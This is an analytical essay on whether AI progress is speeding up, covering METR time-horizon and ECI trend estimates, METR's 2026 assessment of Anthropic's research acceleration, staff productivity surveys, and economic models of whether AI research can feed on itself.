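The usual test for a change of pace checks whether two trends, one before a given date and one after, fit the data much better than a single trend. At the standard threshold, it wrongly finds a change in 5% of cases where there was none. That error rate holds only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data.

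An analyst who tries many dates and reports the best one is more likely to raise a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates use nearly the same data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%. The econometrician Donald Andrews published thresholds that correct for this search in 1993. In the simplest case, a shift in the average of a long series, the test statistic must exceed 3.84 if the date was fixed in advance, and nearly 9 if the analyst searched the middle 70% of the series for it. For short series, the corrected thresholds are approximate.

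Choosing where a trend starts is a less obvious form of the same search. The 89-day doubling time comes from starting in 2024, a year people singled out because progress had seemed to speed up then. METR's first report had suggested that the pace might have risen that year, but *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, points out that only six data points supported this.

Such estimates can change a lot. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, METR's estimate for the two years together was shorter than either.

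Epoch's forecasting test offers some protection against false breaks, because a false break usually makes predictions worse. The piecewise line, which searches for a break date, was judged by how well it predicted later scores. The reasoning split avoids that search by sorting models by how they work. But Epoch's researchers already knew in 2026 that reasoning models had done well, and testing on the same history can't remove that knowledge.

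The timing also doesn't quite fit the reasoning explanation. According to Todd, Epoch dates the start of the faster ECI trend to early 2024, several months before OpenAI previewed o1. With so few models, the true date could easily be later, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but it suggests that the cause would be hard to identify from the scores alone. A cleaner test would be to predict the date and size of a change in advance, then check the prediction against new models.

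### Record-setting models

Epoch and METR have usually drawn their trends through record-setters, the models that scored higher than all earlier ones. This makes sense if we want to know what the best available AI can do, but it is a problem when scores are noisy, because a model can set a record by luck.

The more models are released, the more luck inflates the best measured score. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 ECI points and several equally good models come out in the same half-year, the best measured score will be too high by an average of 1.7 points with two models and 4.6 with ten. Releasing ten models instead of two therefore raises the best score by nearly 3 points even though the models are no better, and at 15 points a year that looks like more than two months of progress.

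Frequent releases can distort a trend even when capabilities are measured perfectly. If a developer splits one big upgrade into five small ones, the chart has five points instead of one. An analysis that counts every release equally gives that period five times the weight.

Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record. Another included every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including the disappointing ones. The other two used the best score to date for each day, either holding it flat until the next record or drawing a straight line between records, so that periods with many releases counted no more than periods with few. All four versions led to the same broad conclusions, so the 2024 speed-up is unlikely to come only from more releases.

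METR's series is also incomplete, because METR doesn't test every important model and tends to prioritize those it is assessing for risk. After the May 2026 update, the series still had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. It has so few recent points that adding any one of the missing models could noticeably change the slope.

### Curves that match the past and then part

Several curves may fit the same trend, even one with no measurement problems. The table below compares a straight line, 98.3 + 15t, with a hyperbola, 1,050/(10 − t) − 5, where t is in years. The scores are invented but resemble ECI scores, and we assume the data end at year 3.

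| Year | Straight line | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 113.3 | 111.7 |
| 2 | 128.3 | 126.3 |
| 3 | 143.3 | 145.0 |
| 4 | 158.3 | 170.0 |
| 5 | 173.3 | 205.0 |
| 6 | 188.3 | 257.5 |

Up to year 3, the straight line and the hyperbola are never more than about 2 points apart, which is less than the typical error in the earlier example. By year 4 the gap is almost 12 points. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the hyperbola then implies tasks about five times as long as the straight line does. In year 10 the straight line reaches 248 and the hyperbola goes to infinity.

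Real data have the same problem. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to METR's revised results. The models fitted the data about equally well and produced similar curves for the past, but their forecasts were very different.

METR prefers an exponential because, for models released up to March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. METR also rejected the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. When the data cover only the early part of such a curve, tiny differences in them lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. That is a sound reason not to forecast with a logistic curve, but growth could still level off.

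More data would help, but the most useful points will arrive only after the curves separate, when a fast takeoff could already be well under way. Until then, forecasters have to choose between curves mostly on evidence about causes, such as how much AI speeds up AI research and whether compute can keep growing. A slightly better fit is weak evidence for the hyperbola, because the differences in fit are smaller than the noise.

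### Do the metrics confirm each other?

Three metrics that speed up together are closer to one piece of evidence than three, because they measure many of the same models from the same few developers.

Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that the speed-up in both ECI and the time horizon could be an artefact. To say that progress has accelerated, we need a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 on ECI is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that this equality comes from the assumed S-shape of the benchmark curves. Other shapes could fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently.

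In Lewis's example, the time horizon grew by more hours from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 than in all the progress before it, but that increase was little more than one doubling. Neither hours nor doublings are obviously the right scale for "capability".

Benchmark designers add to the problem because they write tests that can distinguish between the models available at the time. If their habits changed around 2024, the measured pace could change without any change in the models. ECI is especially vulnerable to this because it estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together.

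Lewis is right that the acceleration factor depends on the scale used, so "two to three times as fast" is not a measurement of intelligence. But the artefact probably explains only part of the 2024 change.

METR's task lengths come from timing people, and those times don't depend on which AI models happen to be current.

### Why measurement is getting harder

By late 2026 METR's older tasks were too short to measure the best models, so the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

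That is close to the pace of about 3.5 months that *METR Time Horizons* estimated early in the year. The time horizon therefore shows no clear sign of a second acceleration in 2026, although an average over several years would be slow to show one. By November, METR's tasks also didn't show the slowdown that the post expected in 2026 or 2027, though it may still come. The post argued that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of compute they spent on reinforcement learning, and that they couldn't keep doing so once the share was large.

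Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Three timed attempts at a one-week task would take about 120 hours, and some attempts would fail. METR can ask experts to estimate the time instead, but errors in their estimates directly affect the top of the curve, where any recent acceleration would appear.

Progress is even harder to measure on work that needs judgment, because there may be no agreed way to score it. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two ratings show improvement, but it takes at least three to compare one change with the next and tell whether progress is speeding up. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

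Records from inside AI companies could fill some of the gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures on real work at OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from ECI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios were constant, they would not affect the case for acceleration, because the internal and extrapolated horizons would grow at the same rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

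This is a valid reason not to treat benchmark growth as growth in useful work. But the series covers only four months at one company, and staff may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

### Have discoveries sped up?

Another way to avoid relying on benchmarks is to count the discoveries people and AI models make. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for changes of slope in public records of software flaws, mathematics and algorithms. It highlights January 2026 as when AI's effects might become visible. Using the same date for every series avoids searching each one for the date that best fits a change in slope, but METR already had half a year of results by August, which could have influenced its choice of date.

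The clearest change is in security vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Share of 2026 reports credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | At least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 1.3% |

These counts depend on effort as well as ability. Companies have spent heavily on looking for flaws, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. Many of the flaws found are also minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 credited to AI were of low severity. The number of vulnerabilities reported rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number attackers are known to have exploited rose by only 10%, though exploitation often comes months or years later.

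In mathematics, monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743. More papers need not mean more important results, so METR also checked well-known lists of open problems. It found three that AI had helped to solve in 2026, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. One was the Jacobian conjecture, to which the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the model Claude Fable found a counterexample. The conjecture is on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems, but only five of those had answers by August, too few to give a reliable rate.

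Algorithms matter most for takeoff, since better ones make AI cheaper to train and run, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on algorithmic progress. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. In the nanoGPT speedrun, where people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had made five credited contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. Speedrun records have fallen regularly since September 2025, after eight quiet months, and METR thinks uncredited use of AI could be one reason.

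METR calls the lack of acceleration in algorithms "somewhat of a puzzle", because AI models have set records on individual optimisation problems at trivial cost. Some of these series may be too sparse or too close to their limits to show acceleration. AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to keep better training methods secret, so even if they are finding them faster than before, public records like these could show no speed-up for a long time.

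## What can one laboratory's speed-up establish?

Readers have drawn three conclusions from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic: that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, that AI is the cause, and that the acceleration will continue. The evidence for faster improvement is fairly good, but the public evidence that AI caused it is weaker. One year of faster progress is little basis for predicting how long it will last.

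### What METR examined

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

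Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models itself. Anthropic told METR when each of these models became available to most employees, so METR could put them on the same timeline as the public ones.

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests and redact anything that was not already public. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR might lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than they normally would, though none of this means the findings are wrong.

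### How much faster?

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team agreed, and METR said that neither 1.3 times nor 3 times would be a surprise. News reports tended to drop the restriction to well-specified tasks. Scripps News, for example, reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

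The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal index, the AECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post that redraws METR's chart, gives the recent rate as about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score, but not METR's choice of which models to include or its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the benchmark scores alone can't prove that Anthropic sped up much. METR's conclusion also draws on the redacted evidence.

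The acceleration factor depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. METR notes that Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make later progress look faster. If its normal rate was 18 points a year, the acceleration factor falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the models already get nearly everything right. Small changes in score then have large effects on the index. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 52.5% corresponds to 1 point of ability, but a rise from 95% to 97.5% corresponds to about 7. Those 7 points equal three months of progress at the recent rate, and a few faulty questions could account for them.

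### What the 1.4 measures

The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) both describe the figure in roughly those words, but that description could refer to two different calculations. METR may have re-estimated Anthropic's own acceleration on a scale that every developer's results help to set. Or it may have fitted one trend to models from every developer, in which case 1.4 describes the industry as a whole. Either way, the data include Anthropic's own models, so the 1.4 doesn't measure its rivals' acceleration and can't show that a similar speed-up happened elsewhere.

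One of METR's two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. Some of the apparent speed-up would then come from an error in the starting point, and 1.9 would be too high. This would explain the whole gap only if the earlier rate were about 21 points a year instead of 15, which is a large correction.

Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The other developers' scores would then exaggerate their models' ability, and 1.9 would be the better guide to Anthropic's progress.

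### The August risk report

Anthropic had already published its own estimate in its August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator from figures in the private report, and thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

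METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy also defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

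That is a reasonable interpretation, but METR's figure doesn't show whether it is correct. METR compared recent progress with the average over about a year and a half, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. Anthropic could therefore double its average rate and still not meet the policy's standard.

### What would have happened otherwise?

A before-and-after comparison can show that progress sped up, but explaining why requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI's help. Using the old rate as that estimate assumes that nothing else changed around October 2025.

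METR guesses that AI is responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, so its 80% guess applies to October 2026, not to the previous year as a whole.

We can work out what this guess implies about progress without AI. Let f be the acceleration factor, and c the factor Anthropic would have reached without AI's help. If the contributions simply add up, AI's share of the acceleration is

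(f − c)/(f − 1).

If f is 1.9 and AI's share is 80%, c is about 1.18, meaning Anthropic would have been progressing about 18% faster than before even without AI. If c is 1.18 but f is really 1.4, AI's share falls to 55%. If f and c are both 1.9, AI's share is zero.

Nobody can observe c. Researchers often estimate quantities like this from similar untreated cases, but every leading developer uses AI in its research, so none of them shows what progress would look like without it. Researchers could also try to estimate c from changes in staff, compute and training methods. METR saw data on all of these, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise.

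### Weighing clues from one case

Political scientists and historians often have to explain a single event, such as the outbreak of a war, with no comparable cases to test their explanation against. One method they use is process tracing. They list the rival explanations and ask, for each clue, how likely it would be if each explanation were true. For two explanations A and B,

odds of A over B after the clue = odds before × P(clue if A) / P(clue if B).

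Evidence is strong only if one explanation makes it much more likely than the other does. For example, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If METR had, say, a 5% chance of reaching this conclusion when compute was the cause and a 90% chance when it was not, someone who began with even odds should move to 18 to 1 against compute.

By contrast, it is a weak clue that Anthropic's researchers feel faster, because they would probably feel that way whatever had caused the acceleration.

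Four other explanations remain, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Expected pattern in Anthropic's scores |
|---|---|
| Larger model tier | One jump when the larger models arrive, then the old rate |
| More benchmark tuning | Faster gains on the benchmarks Anthropic targets than on others |
| Reasoning methods | One lasting rise in the rate, similar to OpenAI's in 2024 |
| AI labour | A rate that rises as better models reach the researchers |

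Several of these may be true at once, and METR's 80% leaves room for that.

### A larger model tier

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model in a new tier above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest. Bigger models usually score higher, so some of the recent gain may be a jump that Anthropic can't repeat every year.

The unreleased models are evidence that the speed-up was more than a one-time jump. Their capabilities continue to rise steeply after Mythos Preview, and METR thought the newer ones made a lasting change more plausible than a jump. Mowshowitz notes that including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

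But a jump could still be part of the explanation. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the data quite well. Researchers need time to make good use of a new model, so dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gave a slope 1.69 times the old one.

Whether a gain comes entirely from a faster rate or partly from a one-time jump matters most for forecasts. If the old rate was 15 points a year, a gain of 28.5 points in one year could mean that the rate is now 1.9 times as high, in which case we should expect another 28.5 points the following year. It could also mean that the rate is 1.63 times as high, which gives 24.5 points, and that a one-time jump added the other 4. In that case we should expect only 24.5 points the following year.

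METR's finding on compute may not rule out a jump of this kind, as dprkay points out. Anthropic's compute could have grown steadily while the company used less of it on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 than the trend allowed. Mythos Preview would then be a jump relative to those models but not to the compute trend.

When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the remaining models still improved by 34.8 points a year, even faster than the Mythos line. A larger tier can't directly explain gains in models outside it. Anthropic could have trained its smaller models on outputs from Mythos, which would let them catch up quickly for a while, though dprkay considers this only a partial explanation.

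### Benchmark tuning

Tuning to the benchmarks could explain the acceleration only if Anthropic started doing more of it around October 2025. A constant amount would raise all the scores without changing their trend much. Such tuning is a reasonable concern because most of the benchmarks in the AECI are internal, and Anthropic's researchers can see which ones their models fail.

Outside scores provide a partial check. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's break in late 2025 is also visible in the ordinary ECI, without internal benchmarks or unreleased models. Tuning to internal tests is therefore unlikely to explain the whole speed-up. But the speed-up could still reflect a general shift in training towards tasks with clear answers, which would raise scores on both indexes and do less for open-ended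 work. METR says the link between its benchmark figures and broader ability is uncertain.

### A late arrival of reasoning methods

nostalgebraist also proposes what I would be tempted to call the obvious rival, if it had not taken so long for anyone to propose it.

OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by about the same factor a year or so later. nostalgebraist asks why, if reasoning methods explain OpenAI's speed-up, they shouldn't also explain Anthropic's.

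This explanation fits the size of the change well. If large-scale training in reasoning would have doubled Anthropic's rate anyway, then c is about 2 and AI labour has contributed almost nothing to the speed-up.

The timing is less convincing. Anthropic had a reasoning model by February 2025, about eight months before the break that METR measured, so the delay must have come from the time Anthropic took to expand reasoning training. METR also reviewed internal metrics on reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind reasoning models, and still guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration. Its view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is compatible with a late boost from reasoning, as long as AI labour became the main cause during 2026.

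### AI labour

AI labour has the opposite problem, because it explains 2026 better than 2025. Models take months to develop, so whatever sped up the releases of late 2025 had probably begun by the middle of that year. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. Even if both figures are too high, they suggest that AI was much less useful when Anthropic was developing the first of the faster-improving models.

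Tom's Hardware reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These results show that AI could help with research, but making existing code faster is only one part of building a better model.

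The researchers METR interviewed gave different explanations for the acceleration. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and a third favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. As with compute, hiring could explain the acceleration only if Anthropic's research staff began growing faster than before. If the staff was already growing quickly before October 2025, that growth was part of the old trend.

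METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. Researchers described only "signs of life". If AI caused most of the acceleration, it did so mainly by helping people.

### Trusting a verdict without its evidence

Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Outsiders can still treat METR's conclusion as some evidence by asking how likely METR would be to reach it if it were wrong.

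Suppose someone starts out thinking that AI labour and reasoning methods are equally likely to be the main cause of Anthropic's break. The break resembles OpenAI's, which they think is twice as likely if reasoning was the cause, so the odds become 2 to 1 for reasoning. They also think METR would credit AI 60% of the time if AI was the main cause and 20% of the time if reasoning was. METR did credit AI, which triples the odds for AI to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. But if METR would credit AI 40% of the time when reasoning was the main cause, the probability is only 43%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on METR's reliability.

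There are reasons to think METR's assessment is fairly reliable. METR saw much more than anyone else outside Anthropic, and Mowshowitz says its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. But most of what METR knew came from Anthropic, whose own staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

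Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster. Secrecy may well slow Anthropic's competitors, but it also means that the best evidence on what caused the acceleration can't persuade anyone who doubts METR's judgment.

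### How much faster do staff work?

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own productivity than METR gives for the company's progress. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also measure individual productivity, which can increase more than the pace of the company's progress, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run.

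Earlier figures had caused similar disputes. One Anthropic system card, a document that describes a new model and its tests, reported a median twofold gain for heavy users and a mean gain of more than threefold. In an online discussion that wunan started, sceptics replied that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as an earlier METR study had found.

METR made related criticisms of the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic had used the survey to argue that AI was *not* close to automating research, so weak surveys can mislead in either direction.

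Anthropic later appeared to endorse a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Taken literally, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have technical staff who each did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

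Counting code avoids self-reports but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that it still implies a more than twofold gain, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree.

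Kwa's conclusion could follow from a simple model in which research output depends equally on code and on everything else, growing with the square root of each. Eight times as much code would then multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. If half of that code is padding, output only doubles. The result depends heavily on code quality, which a count of lines can't measure.

AI can greatly speed up individual staff while speeding up the company much less. Cotra estimates that researchers might have to work about ten times faster for AI to double overall progress, which is close to the figure from the polls. This agreement only weakly supports the polls, because Cotra's estimate has a wide range and the polls could be wrong by a large factor.

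### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published more detail about AI's role in its research, but on a different question. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks unaided. Their success rate was 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

This measures what AI can do for researchers, whereas METR's 1.9 measures how fast the resulting models improve. Doubling what AI can do need not double the rate of improvement. If such tasks took a quarter of a researcher's time, and every success saved all the time the task would have taken, doubling the success rate from 46% to 92% would free only about another 12% of the working week.

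The average also hides large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The tasks that agents do badly could still slow research down. And because staff choose which tasks to hand over, they may learn to avoid the ones that agents usually fail, which would raise the success rate even if the agents didn't improve.

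A single success rate also can't show whether the agents are improving faster than before. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) found that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. It warned that overall progress probably would not keep pace with those measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

Naam uses OpenAI's internal data as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness. Critics object that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI, and that some of the tasks staff give to agents may be impossible, which would lower the success rate no matter how good the agents were.

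### Will it last?

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is weaker than a forecast that acceleration will continue, since bottlenecks may appear only once research speeds up. Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how closely it examined them.

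A lasting rise in the rate of progress is also different from continued acceleration. If the AECI keeps rising by 29 points a year, Anthropic will keep improving at about twice its old rate without accelerating further. dprkay suspects that the rate has risen in stages, to about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and to about 2 times only recently. That would look more like self-reinforcing acceleration, but the pattern depends on a few unreleased models with wide error bars, and dprkay accepts that it may be noise.

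How long the speed-up lasts depends partly on its cause. A larger model tier gives a jump that ends once the new tier is in place. Reasoning methods may have less room for further gains, since dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too high to double again. AI labour has more room to grow, since each model can help to build a better one, but using more of it costs more. dprkay notes that use by OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile doubled between July 10 and August 15, to $7,500 a day. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, five more doublings at the same pace would bring it to $24,000 a day per researcher in about six months. Companies can't increase use that quickly for long, so further gains would have to come mostly from better or cheaper models.

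## Can data from four firms show whether AI research feeds on itself?

Even if AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, progress might settle at the new rate instead of accelerating further. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce better AI, but improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whether AI research can feed on itself depends on which effect is stronger. Economists have tried to measure both with data from a handful of companies.

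### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency with each 1% increase in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Research effort combines human researchers, compute for experiments, and the AI models used in the research.

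Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that both tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. To estimate how capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, they use the slope of ECI scores against the logarithm of training compute, assuming that better algorithms work like extra compute. The slope is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

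With a return of 1, progress keeps its pace only if research effort doubles each time algorithmic efficiency does. The 4.5 extra points must therefore double research effort, or add about 15% per point, compounded continuously. If each point adds more than that, progress accelerates. If it adds less, progress slows unless companies add staff or compute.

Nobody has measured how much each point adds, so the paper makes a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Meeting it would have required an almost twelvefold gain. Staff reported an average gain of about twelvefold in the October 2026 polls, but with a newer model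 that almost certainly scores higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain per point was probably still too small. Both reported gains probably overstate the rise in research effort, since they are self-reports of individual productivity.

But the threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list tripling as one estimate of annual algorithmic progress and a tenfold increase as another. At the tenfold rate, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% a point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration is useful for seeing which numbers matter, but it can't establish whether AI research exceeds the threshold.

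Spending data offer another way to estimate the gain per point. If companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs, the gain per point equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI models, multiplied by a factor for the value of better models relative to more copies. Cunningham and colleagues put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI models to reach the threshold. Companies publish almost nothing about that share.

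Experiments could measure the gain more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. For the gain per ECI point to meet the 15% threshold, Fable 5 would have to be less than four points ahead of Opus 4.6. At the recent pace on Anthropic's own index, four points takes about seven weeks, and the two releases were about four months apart, so the gain per point was probably below the threshold, although this was one small task.

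The gain per point can also change. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But acceleration can fade. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI improved that process until it needed no compute, total compute would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

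### Can labour replace compute?

AI can propose thousands of ideas, but researchers still need chips to test them. The speedup from extra AI labour therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits overall progress.

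Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

Ȧ = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ.

K is research compute, L is labour, and F combines them into research effort. The exponent φ captures whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, λ allows for duplicated work when many researchers work in parallel, and θ sets the scale. Research effort is

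F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on compute. The table shows how much research effort grows when labour multiplies and compute stays fixed, starting from equal amounts of each and giving both equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
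| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 |

Now suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to A.

If σ is above 1, research effort eventually grows in proportion to labour, and so to A. Then Ȧ scales as A^(φ+λ), and the growth rate Ȧ/A scales as A^(φ+λ−1). The growth rate keeps rising if φ + λ is greater than 1, which may well be true.

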